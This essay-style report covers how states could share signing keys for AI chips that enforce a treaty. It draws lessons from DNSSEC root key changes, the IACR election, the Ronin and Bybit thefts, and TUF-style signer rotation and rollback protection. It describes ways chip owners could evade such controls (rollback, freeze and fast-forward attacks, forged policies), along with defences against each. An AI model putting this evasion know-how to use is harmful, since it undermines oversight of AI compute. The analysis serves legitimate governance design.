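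During the overlap, answers carry two sets of signatures and could become too long for the fastest way of sending them, so Verisign will shorten its RSA zone key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. Critics calculated that this lowers the key's strength from about 112 bits of security to between 90 and 96. ICANN accepts the loss because each zone key is exposed for only about 110 days, which it considers too little time for an attacker to break it. This reasoning would not apply to chips that store a long-lived key for each signer.

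A security advisory committee asked why the overlap had to last two years when RFC 5011 requires only 30 days, and suggested ending it once enough resolvers had the new key. ICANN replied that its data were too unreliable for that. When it revoked the first root key, reports suggested that reliance on the key had fallen, but then the traffic gradually rose again. ICANN therefore kept the fixed period, which it can extend or shorten by whole quarters if problems appear.

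ICANN also prepares several sets of signatures for each quarter, so that it can go forward, stay where it is or return to the previous stage. Some commenters worried that someone could use the stored signatures to send the root back to an earlier stage without permission. ICANN replied that it already worked this way and would take the concern into account. States that stored signed extensions of an old AI policy would face the same risk.

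ECDSA would not protect the root against a large quantum computer, so ICANN may have to change the algorithm again. An AI chip might be obsolete before such a change was complete, which is another reason to build support for several algorithms into the chips from the start.

### What rival states could copy

Rival states could use scripts and witnesses when they create their keys. State A could publish its script, generate its key in front of observers from B and C, and read the public key aloud so they could compare it with the one in the chips. The observers could also check the seals and serial numbers. To reduce the risk that A had tampered with the hardware security module (HSM), the observers could choose it at random from ten identical devices and take several of the others home to dismantle.

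This would be strong evidence that the key was created properly, but weaker evidence about how A used it later. PTI's ceremonies are convincing partly because outsiders see every planned use of the key. A would probably not let its rivals into the building for every signing, and nobody could show them that A had no secret copy of the key.

Spare capacity is easier to copy, since each state could keep HSMs at two sites and appoint more officials than it needs. The sites should be far apart. The pandemic kept all the officers at home at once, so a state may also want officials who live near each site. The abandoned 2023 key suggests that states should check how long the manufacturer will support an HSM before putting its public key into millions of chips.

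Signing ahead needs more care. Suppose A, B and C must all sign each quarterly extension of a policy. If they sign and exchange four extensions in January, a broken safe cannot shut down anyone's chips that year, but no state can refuse to renew the policy until the next January. They could avoid this by separating signing from release, as PTI does with its extra signatures. Each state would sign all four extensions in January but publish one signature each quarter, keeping the rest in its own vault. It could still refuse by not publishing, and a fault in its HSM would not look like a refusal, because the signatures would already exist. A thief who broke into the vault could publish the signatures early, but this could only prolong a policy that the state had already approved.

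States could also copy the long overlap between old and new keys, because some data centres will be slow to update. If chips can prove which keys they hold, states could measure readiness for a new key better than ICANN can, at least in the data centres that inspectors know about.

The root's history is much weaker evidence of whether the states would agree to sign. PTI's officers are not delegates of their governments, and no government has to consent to a ceremony. In both of the 2020 emergencies, everyone involved wanted the signing to go ahead. They were approving a short list of keys whose origin they could check, which leaves far less to argue about than an AI policy. Sixteen years of successful ceremonies therefore show that a group with a shared goal can look after a key, but they don't show whether a group would keep signing when one member might gain by stopping.

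When the key change broke a mail server in October 2026, its administrator could add the new key by hand or turn off signature checking. Anyone who runs a resolver can choose which root key it trusts, but a chip that enforces a treaty cannot leave that choice to its owner, who may be trying to escape the rules. If an AI chip missed a key change, its owner could not repair it alone, so the states would need a recovery procedure that the owner could not abuse.

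## How shared keys have been lost, stolen and misused

ICANN, and later its affiliate PTI, have kept the internet's root key safe since 2010, but other groups that shared a key have lost it, had it stolen or been tricked into using it. This section describes one case of each failure, two from cryptocurrency finance and one from a learned society. Nobody has counted the shared keys that caused no trouble, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often keys held by states would fail.

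### A lost key in a cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its board with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. In its autumn 2025 election for seven posts, three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee permanently lost his part, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could read the result, although the other two trustees had already submitted their parts.

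IACR voided the election and started a new one on 21 November with the same candidates. The trustee resigned and the association replaced him. It also announced a written procedure for trustees and a lower threshold that would let any two of the three decrypt the result.

Requiring two keys instead of three makes an election less vulnerable to lost keys but more vulnerable to stolen ones. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 2% chance of having it stolen. Under the 3-of-3 rule, lost keys would ruin about 6% of elections, and thieves would get enough keys in about eight elections in a million. Under the 2-of-3 rule, each would happen in about 0.12% of elections.

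heise online's *WTF* describes the change as a slight weakening of the system. One reader of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), a post by a well-known security writer, objected that two trustees could now collude and suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead. In fact, a fourth trustee would have been enough. A 3-of-4 rule still works after one lost key, and two colluders cannot defeat it.

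Three approvers who must all sign face the same risk as IACR's original trustees. If C lost its key, A and B could perhaps extend the current policy, but the three states could never approve a new one. They also could not replace C's key in the chips, because that update would need a signature made with the lost key. IACR could rerun its vote, but states could not easily start again with millions of chips already in use.

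If one state lost its key under a 5-of-7 rule, the others could still sign new policies, but the lost key would count as a permanent refusal. Five of the remaining six states would have to sign every new policy, so the system could withstand only one further refusal instead of two.

### How a state could back up its key

The simplest backup is an identical copy of the key in a second HSM, but each copy gives a thief another place to steal the key from. If the state splits the key into shares instead, it can protect against both loss and theft.

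| How the state stores its key | Losses it can survive | Places a thief must break into |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 0 | 1 |
| The same key in two devices | 1 | 1 |
| The same key in three devices | 2 | 1 |
| Five shares, any three of which can sign | 2 | 3 |

If the state split its key into five shares, it would use a threshold signature at home. If its signature algorithm made this impractical, it could keep the key in one HSM and split only the code that decrypts the backup, much as PTI does, but a thief could still take the whole key from the HSM.

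Each state could also have a spare key. Each chip would store two public keys for every state and accept a signature from either as that state's single vote. The state could generate the spare in an HSM from a different manufacturer, so that a fault in one model would not destroy both keys. If a thief used the spare, the state could tell from the signature which key to replace. But the chip would have to list both keys under one name, or the state would have two votes.

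A state should also test its backups. Helios trustees need their private keys only after voting ends, so a loss can go unnoticed until it is too late to fix. A state that signs four policies a year would soon notice a fault in its main HSM but might not open the backup for a decade. Once a year, its officials could restore the backup in a sealed room and use it to sign a test message in a format that no chip would accept as a policy.

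A small state might leave the backup of its key with an ally that has better vaults, which would let the ally sign in the small state's name.

### One company behind five of nine keys

Ronin is a blockchain run by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity. Its users move cryptocurrency to and from the Ethereum blockchain over a bridge. In 2022, a withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from any five of nine computers called validators.

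On 23 March 2022, thieves used forged withdrawals to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from the Ronin network. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, they had got into Sky Mavis's systems through an employee who fell for a targeted phishing message. Sky Mavis ran four of the network's nine validators, so the thieves still needed one more signature to reach the required five.

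The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. In November 2021, it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf because the company was struggling with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The thieves therefore obtained the DAO's signature through Sky Mavis's systems.

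Stealing from the bridge was meant to require compromising five validators, but breaking into one company was enough. Although the bridge counted the signatures correctly, the signers were not independent.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. The FBI later attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation based in North Korea.

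Ronin raised the threshold from five to eight and replaced all of Sky Mavis's validators. It also recruited more validators, with a long-term goal of over 100, and decided to require human approval for large withdrawals. After the relaunch, it introduced "governors" who vote on new validators and changes to the bridge's daily limit, according to ForkLog.

The thieves' five signatures would not have been enough under the 8-of-9 rule. But Ronin had chosen a threshold of five because some validators could not keep up with the network. With a threshold of eight, any two faulty validators could stop withdrawals, and so could Sky Mavis alone.

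Adding validators helps only if different people run them. Ronin blamed the theft on having too few validators, but the bigger problem was who controlled them. If nine separate operators had run them, the thieves would have had to break into five organisations.

### Checking that allies hold their own keys

A treaty's signers could become dependent on each other in the same way. Suppose state D has few engineers and asks its ally A to run its signing system during a crisis, and A keeps its access afterward. The chips still count A and D as two signers, although anyone who breaks into A's systems can sign for both. D's government may believe it still controls its signing system.

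Other states could test whether D can sign without A. Observers would visit both countries' signing sites at the same time, check that the rooms had no connection to the outside, and give each site a random message to sign. Two valid signatures would show that each site had a working key. But the test could not rule out that A or anyone else had a copy of D's key, because signatures made with a copy look exactly the same.

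Observers would have better evidence if they had watched D generate the key inside an HSM designed never to release it. They would also need to know who maintains the HSM, who employs its operators and whether anyone can access it remotely. If A supplied the HSM, for example, D's independence would depend on A's honesty.

The treaty could also require that any permission to sign for another state expire automatically, as policies do. If Axie DAO's permission had lasted only a month at a time, it would have lapsed long before the theft.

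The parties could group signers that share equipment, staff or suppliers, and require more signatures than the largest group could provide. At Ronin, the largest group could provide five signatures, exactly the number needed. If three of a treaty's seven signers relied on equipment run by A, a 5-of-7 rule would still require at least two signatures from outside that group.

Some governments would refuse to open their signing sites to foreign observers, and their rivals would then be wise to count close allies as one signer.

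The states would also need better ways of detecting theft than Ronin had. Ronin eventually noticed the theft because money was missing. Someone who forged a looser AI policy could choose to load it only in their own data centres, and nothing would go missing. Inspectors would find it only by checking which policy those chips were running.

### Signers who trusted the same screen

Thieves can also get valid signatures without stealing a key or gaining permission to use it. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft that the FBI (2025) attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, a store for funds that an exchange does not need every day. Moving it required at least three signers, who reviewed and signed transactions in a web application called Safe{Wallet}.

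The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer. They used it to add a few lines of code to the web application two days before the theft, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) found that the code did nothing unless someone was using Bybit's wallet. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code saved a copy of the transaction, replaced its contents and sent the replacement to the signer's device to be signed. It then put the original contents back, so the next signer would probably have seen a routine transfer on the screen.

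The transaction that Bybit's signers actually approved changed one entry in the wallet's storage, the address of the program that controlled the wallet. It moved no money itself, but the new address pointed to a program written by the attackers, who could then empty the wallet without any more signatures from Bybit.

The signers could in principle have noticed the change on their own devices. Some hardware wallets display the fields of a message before signing it, and one field would have shown an unusual type of operation. But most of the data was unreadable to a person, and Bybit had legitimately used the same type of operation a month earlier. Other devices show only a string of characters, so the signer has to trust the computer. Rivas and colleagues do not know exactly which devices the signers used, but they conclude that the signers approved the messages without checking them carefully.

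The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found no sign that anyone had compromised Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe confirmed that the malicious code came from its side, rebuilt its infrastructure and restored the service in phases. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe's server now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature does not match the contents.

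Requiring more signatures would have done little to prevent this theft, because every additional signer would have used the same application. A treaty would have the same weakness if all the states reviewed and signed policies through software supplied by one secretariat.

The Bybit signers also approved a change to the wallet's control program without realising it. The equivalent for AI chips would be an apparently minor policy update that also changed the table of signers. States could reduce this risk by designing chips so that ordinary updates cannot change the table. Rivas and colleagues similarly argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers.

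### Confirming what a signature covers

A state cannot easily tell what a finished firmware file contains. Its engineers can read the source code, the human-readable version of the program, but the chip runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Someone could show every state the same harmless source code and then ask them to sign a file built from different code.

With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Ordinary software often isn't reproducible because compilers may add details such as the time and the folder name, so two files that behave identically can have completely different hashes. The developers have to remove these differences before the states can compare their results.

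To sign a policy, each state would go through the following steps:

1. Its engineers review the source code and agree with the other states on the exact version, compiler and settings.
2. They compile the code on their own computers, which have no network connection, and calculate the hash of the resulting file.
3. Diplomats compare the hashes in person or over separate channels. If one differs, nobody signs.
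4. An official loads the file into the signing device, which calculates the hash itself and shows it on its own screen. The official compares it with a printed copy from the engineers.
5. A different computer checks the finished signature against the state's own copy of the file before anyone sends it abroad.

The official has to compare all 64 hexadecimal characters of the hash. Checking only the first four and last four could miss a substitution, because an attacker could keep altering a malicious file, without affecting what it does, until those eight characters matched. This would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which a modern computer can easily make.

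Each state should also check the signatures it receives from others against the file it compiled itself. If state A has been tricked into signing a different file, state B can discover this because A's signature will not match B's file. At Bybit, the first signature did not match the transaction that the second signer apparently saw, so an independent check would have revealed the mismatch.

Matching hashes leave two problems. A compromised compiler could add the same backdoor to every state's copy, and the hashes would still match. To guard against this, each state could build the compiler from its source code using a different older compiler, then use the result to build the same source code again. The final copies should be identical. The states could also all miss a flaw in the source code, because reproducible builds show only that the file matches the code.

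### Signing keys and AI-driven attacks

The attacks on Ronin and Bybit each began with one person's computer. Evaluations in 2026 indicate that AI systems are getting much better at breaking into computers, which could make such attacks cheaper and let an attacker try every signer at once. Quorum calculations are least reliable against simultaneous attacks, because one newly discovered flaw could expose several states' keys on the same day.

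States should therefore keep their signing keys off connected systems and use different equipment from one another where they can. Even an offline device will sign a malicious file if an official brings it one, so the computers that compile and check each policy need the same protection as the key.

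## Replacing signers and refusing old policies on chips already in use

Between updates, an AI chip that enforces a treaty has to store the keys it accepts, the number of signatures a new policy needs, and the version it last installed. Resetting any one of these can undo the others. If an owner restores last year's key list, a thief can again sign with a stolen key that the states have since replaced. If the owner restores last year's policy, every loophole the states have since closed reopens. The states therefore need one set of rules for how all three may change, and the chip has to apply those rules without outside help.

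### A quorum to change the quorum

In *flexHEG*, a talk about his concept, David Dalrymple asks for "a quorum to change the quorum". This would let a scheme begin with one or a few governments and add signers later without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne's design also allows this.

Going from one signer to two is the hardest step. If A has been signing alone, it can sign a new list that requires signatures from both A and B. A chip that installs this list no longer accepts rules signed only by A. But A could also sign a second list that leaves B out and load it only in its own data centres. B could not detect this from the list it had been shown. Before relying on the arrangement, B should have A's chips prove which list they hold, for example by signing the list's hash.

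The quorum for changing the list of signers also has to be at least as large as the quorum for anything else. If a new policy needed six signatures but a new list needed only four, four states could rewrite the list first and then pass any policy they liked.

### Signatures from the old list and the new one

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, has a rule for replacing signers. Each device stores a root file that lists the accepted keys and the number of signatures required. A new root file must carry enough signatures to satisfy both the old file and itself. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the device checks for at least two from the old keys and three from the new. One signature from a signer on both lists counts towards both requirements.

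The old signers' approval stops outsiders from appointing themselves. The new signers' approval guards against installing a list with too few working keys. Without it, five states could install a list that required six of eight signatures when three of the eight keys were mistyped or lost. With only five working keys, the chips would never accept another update.

The file's version number must also be exactly one higher than the previous file's, so a device that has missed several changes has to install them in order, checking each file against the one before.

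### A stolen key, a new member and a withdrawal

Seven states, A to G, share a rule that requires signatures from any five of them. A thief steals C's key, so C generates a new one, C′. Later, state H joins and the parties raise the requirement to six of eight. Then G leaves the treaty without signing anything, and the others return to five of seven.

| List | Signers | Rule | Needed from the previous list | Needed from the list itself | Who signs it |
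|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 5 of 7 | – | – | Installed at the factory |
| 2 | A, B, C′, D, E, F, G | 5 of 7 | 5 | 5 | A, B, C′, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C′, D, E, F, G, H | 6 of 8 | 5 | 6 | A, B, C′, D, E, H |
| 4 | A, B, C′, D, E, F, H | 5 of 7 | 6 | 5 | A, B, C′, D, E, H |

The thief cannot stop the first change, because the other six states don't need the stolen key. H's signature on list 3 counts only towards the new list, so five existing members must still sign to admit H. G cannot prevent its own removal. Leaving G's key on the list would have had the same effect as losing a key.

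Without version numbers, a chip on list 4 would accept list 2 again, because A, B, C′, D, E and F signed list 2 and are all still on list 4. This would bring G back and drop H.

A chip that has been in a warehouse since the beginning cannot jump straight to list 4, because only four of that list's signatures come from keys on list 1. The chip can install the lists in order, but until it does, it still counts the stolen key as C's vote. Over many years, someone could collect five abandoned keys and sign a false list 2 for chips like this one. The states should therefore destroy keys they have replaced, and inspectors should check stored chips before they go back into use.

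### Separate keys for lists and policies

TUF also reserves its root keys for signing lists and uses other keys to approve software. The holders of the root keys keep them offline. If a thief steals enough of the other keys to approve malicious software, the root key holders can still replace the stolen keys. Uptane, a related standard for updating car software, uses the same division.

Each state could hold a policy key, which it uses four times a year to sign policies, and a list key, which it keeps in a vault until a signer has to be replaced. Someone who stole five policy keys could put a bad policy on the chips but could not lock the states out of them, because replacing signers requires list keys.

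If a thief obtains enough root keys, The Update Framework has no real remedy. It advises assuming that the attackers have taken over the affected machines and replacing the keys by some other route. A sealed chip would probably have to go back to a factory or be scrapped. The parties might therefore require six of seven signatures for a new list of signers while still requiring only five for a new policy, but any two states could then block the replacement of a stolen key.

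### Removing a state that has a veto

If all three approvers must sign, A and B cannot remove C without C's signature, or replace C's key if C loses it. C could therefore leave the treaty, keep its key and go on blocking every new policy, because withdrawal changes nothing on the chip.

When every state must sign a rule change, there seems to be no safe way for chips to drop an absent signer automatically. Suppose chips dropped any signer that had been silent for a year. A chip receives only the messages that its owner delivers, so state A could withhold C's signatures from the chips in its own data centres for a year. A could then change the rules on those chips with B, or alone if B were silent too. The chips could not distinguish this from a real absence. If a state really did stop signing, the others would therefore have to wait until new chips with a new list of signers replaced the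 old ones.

Unanimity also lets A block the replacement of C's stolen key. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposal to TUF's developers, would let key holders replace their own keys by signing with the required number of their old ones, without a signature from the party that appointed them. C would then not need A's permission. However, if C had only one key, the thief could use it to appoint a new one and lock C out. C could guard against a single theft by registering three keys and requiring any two of them to sign a replacement.

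### Old policies with valid signatures

A signature stays valid even after the signers change their minds. In a rollback attack, somebody reinstalls an older policy with genuine signatures to regain a loophole or a looser limit. The usual defence is a version counter, a stored number that can only rise. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) describes how phones use one for the small security programs that handle fingerprints and payments. The phone rejects a program if its version is lower than the stored number and accepts it otherwise, raising the number if the program's version is higher.

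The counter has to be stored where the chip's owner cannot rewrite it. One option is a row of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, so the number of blown fuses is the version number. Fuses are simple to audit, but they run out. A row of 64 lasts five years and four months if the states issue a new version every month, and 16 years if they issue one every quarter. Dalrymple would like policies to change perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. That would use up all 64 fuses in under eleven hours.

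The alternative to fuses is a counter in rewritable memory that accepts a change only with proof of a secret key held inside the chip. This counter can go on almost indefinitely, but its security depends on that key and on the code that uses it. A chip could use fuses to track the signer list and a counter in secure memory to track policies. The signer list might change once a year, so 64 fuses would outlast any chip.

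A thief with enough keys could also sign an update with an enormous version number, making the chip reject every genuine update as out of date. This is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. On a chip that keeps its counter in fuses, the damage would be permanent. Allowing the number to rise only one at a time prevents this, though an isolated chip then has to install every version it has missed.

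Version counters can also hinder legitimate repairs. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) object that rollback protection usually treats every return to an older version as an attack, even when an operator is recovering from a faulty update. Their system for cloud software allows a rollback if an agreed policy authorises it, and records it in a tamper-evident log.

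If version 13 turned out to have a fault, states could sign the rules of version 12 again as version 14. But this needs a new quorum, and a state that benefited from the fault could refuse to sign. States could instead approve the return in advance, by signing version 13 together with a permit to go back to version 12 within the first two weeks. During those weeks, anyone could use the permit, including a state that just preferred the old limit.

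### Updates that never arrive

An owner who cannot go back to an old policy may still be able to avoid a new one through what TUF calls a freeze attack, which means repeatedly giving a device the same old files so that it never detects that newer ones exist. TUF counters this by giving every file an expiry date. For example, according to Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files*, the files for one of the company's products expire after 52 weeks by default, and the company recommends renewing them more often.

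The Update Framework (TUF) was designed for devices whose owners want the updates and whose attackers are other people on the network. The owner of a treaty chip may be the attacker, and also controls the building and the cables. An expiry date still works if the chip's clock is reliable, because it gives the owner a reason to install updates.

The other defence is Petrie and Aarne's periodic licence, which names the lowest version a chip may run. A policy can then last for years, while a two-week licence limits how long anybody can ignore a new policy.

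The chip should also store the highest minimum version it has received. Otherwise, an owner with a stock of licences signed in advance could use one that still allows an older version.

However, whoever signs these licences could use them to lock chips. A licence that demanded a nonexistent version 99, for example, would lock every chip that received it. The states could prevent this by requiring each licence to include the signatures on the version it demands. The licence signers could then demand only versions that a full quorum had already approved, although they could still shut down chips by issuing no licences.

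### Reaching an isolated chip

*Governable AI* (2025), a separate design that also allows m-of-n signatures on its rules, points out that the channel for delivering rules need not be secure, because the signature check reveals any tampering. An update can therefore arrive by hand or through a data diode.

Dalrymple wants every core function of a flexHEG to work behind such a one-way link, partly so that dangerous AI systems have no path to the outside world. He gives the example of proving a chip's location from authenticated satellite signals, which an antenna receives and passes inwards. Policies could arrive by broadcast in the same way.

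A chip behind a one-way link cannot ask for a missing file, so the broadcast has to repeat everything the chip might need, including every signer list issued since it was made. At the middle strength of ML-DSA, a list of eight keys and eight signatures takes about 42 kilobytes, so twenty lists would come to less than a megabyte. More seriously, nobody outside can tell whether the chips have installed anything. The states would have to rely on expiry dates, or on inspectors who could read the installed version inside the building.

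### The advantage of installing last

Rollback protection can put the side that updates first at a disadvantage. Suppose A and B each have 100,000 chips and sign a policy that lowers the cap on training runs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. B installs it on 1 April, but A waits because its old policy is valid until the end of June. For three months, A can train models that B can't, and B can't return its chips to the old policy. Aarne and Petrie raise this risk for voluntary updates, but forced updates also leave a gap, which can last until the old policy expires.

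One remedy is a common start date. Every chip could install the new policy in advance but apply it only on 1 July, when the old one expired everywhere. A state that delayed installing it would gain nothing, because its chips would lock that day. This suits planned changes but is less useful after an unexpected discovery, because the states would have fixed the old policy's expiry date before they knew about the danger. Short licences would help then, and could cut the gap from three months to two weeks.

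The states could also install the policy in batches. If each updated 10,000 chips at a time and waited for proof from the other, neither would be more than 10,000 chips ahead. If A did not match B's third batch, B could stop with 70,000 of its chips still free of the new policy. This works less well if A has five times as many chips as B, because updating equal percentages would leave A with a larger absolute lead at every step.

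A third possibility is to delay the irreversible step. Chips would start running version 13 but leave their counters at 12 until they received a signed confirmation that both sides had finished. If A delayed, B could return to version 12. But A could do the same, so each state would need continuous evidence of what the other's chips were running. Baker and colleagues list several ways to get it, including a hardware counter that detects when somebody swaps the firmware, and queries at random times that the chip must answer before anybody could reinstall the approved version. Electricity meters could show whether the machine had run without interruption.

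All of these remedies except expiry dates and licences fail for chips that a state has falsely reported as lost.

### How well phones and computers have done

The best evidence on rollback protection comes from phones, and it is discouraging. Busch and colleagues collected tens of thousands of security programs from more than a thousand firmware releases by five major manufacturers. Starting from a few dozen known flaws, they found thousands of cases in which a phone could still load a flawed version after the manufacturer had fixed it. About a tenth of these cases persisted in the latest firmware. A later CCC talk, *Not To Be Trusted*, still called missing rollback protection a widespread issue on Android.

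The signature checks in these cases correctly accepted the flawed programs, which carried genuine signatures. Manufacturers often had a counter available but did not raise it when they issued the fix. Samsung told the researchers that it protected models released after the Galaxy S22 but could not add the protection to the older devices they had reported. A treaty could avoid relying on manufacturers to raise the counter by having the chip do so automatically with every version. Samsung's case suggests that the counter has to be part of the original design.

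Busch and colleagues also found that when a manufacturer raised the counter on one phone but not on others, attackers could tell which old program was worth studying, and the other phones were still vulnerable to it. AI chips would have the same problem if the states raised the counter only for serious flaws. A state that was slow to update would be exposed just as everyone learned that the old version was flawed. Raising the counter with every update would avoid revealing which versions had serious flaws, but it would use up fuses faster.

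Since Windows 8, PCs have stored certificates that determine which software may run at start-up. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the original certificates, issued in 2011, expire between 24 June and 19 October 2026, and replacements issued in 2023 have to be installed on the machines. Changes go through a hierarchy of keys, with the hardware maker's at the top. Below it, any single holder of a second type of key can change the lists of allowed and forbidden software. Under a treaty, this would be a 1-of-n rule, which rivals would be unlikely to accept.

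A computer that misses the change keeps working. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it still receives ordinary Windows updates but not new protections for the start-up process. Some machines need new firmware from their maker before they can make the change. Microsoft also told users at an online event that the update procedure stays the same after the expiry dates, so a computer left switched off past those dates can presumably still be updated. This leniency makes sense for a company that wants to keep its customers, but if a treaty chip kept working normally after missing a key change, its owner would have a reason to avoid the change.

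Commercial pressure can also delay a change. Microsoft planned to switch the root key of its update service for connected devices on 26 August 2025, but postponed the switch after customers objected to the impact. States with large data centres would probably object too, and a change would need their signatures.

It is uncertain how far these cases apply to treaty chips. Phone makers have little to lose from an old flaw, whereas rival states would check each other's counters. But a phone's owner is usually the victim of a rollback attack, while the attacker on a treaty chip may be its owner, a government with a laboratory and physical possession of the chip.

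### Limits that no later policy can remove

The measures described so far are meant to let the signers change almost anything while preventing anyone else from making changes. Some people affected by the rules would want certain changes ruled out even for the signers. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to impose such limits irreversibly, so that governments can make credible promises about how they will use the chips. Petrie and Aarne note that this would require a part of the chip's logic that no update could modify.

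It's hard to write such a promise without also ruling out repairs. Suppose the states promise never to set the cap on training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip can easily compare the cap in each new policy with this floor. But a later policy could count every operation ten times. The cap would still read 10²⁴, but the chip would stop a run at 10²³ real operations. To keep the promise, the states would also have to freeze the code that counts operations, and then they couldn't fix errors in it.

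Researchers might discover that the frozen code doesn't count a new kind of arithmetic, so developers can train models ten times larger than the rules allow. The states could not fix the code, because the chip cannot distinguish a repair that counts more operations from a trick that breaks the promise.

One response is to make the permanent part very small and prove mathematically that it does what its designers specified. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a 2010s project of the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. He is less sure about protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attacks. A proof would not have caught the overlooked arithmetic, because the code would have matched an incomplete specification.

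Another response is to let the limit end after five years, by which time most of the chips would be out of frontier use. Or the states could allow a larger quorum to lift it. That would be nearly as good as a permanent limit for a state whose signature the larger quorum required. It would do little for chip owners, private citizens and countries outside the treaty, who have no signature and would benefit most from a limit that the signers could not lift.

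Some promises don't need frozen code. For example, a promise that a chip won't report to any authority over a given link can be kept by putting the chip behind a data diode, which its owner can inspect. The states could patch any of the software without weakening that promise. But the diode would also stop the chip from proving remotely which policy it runs, so a government that wanted this protection for its own data centres would have to let inspectors in.
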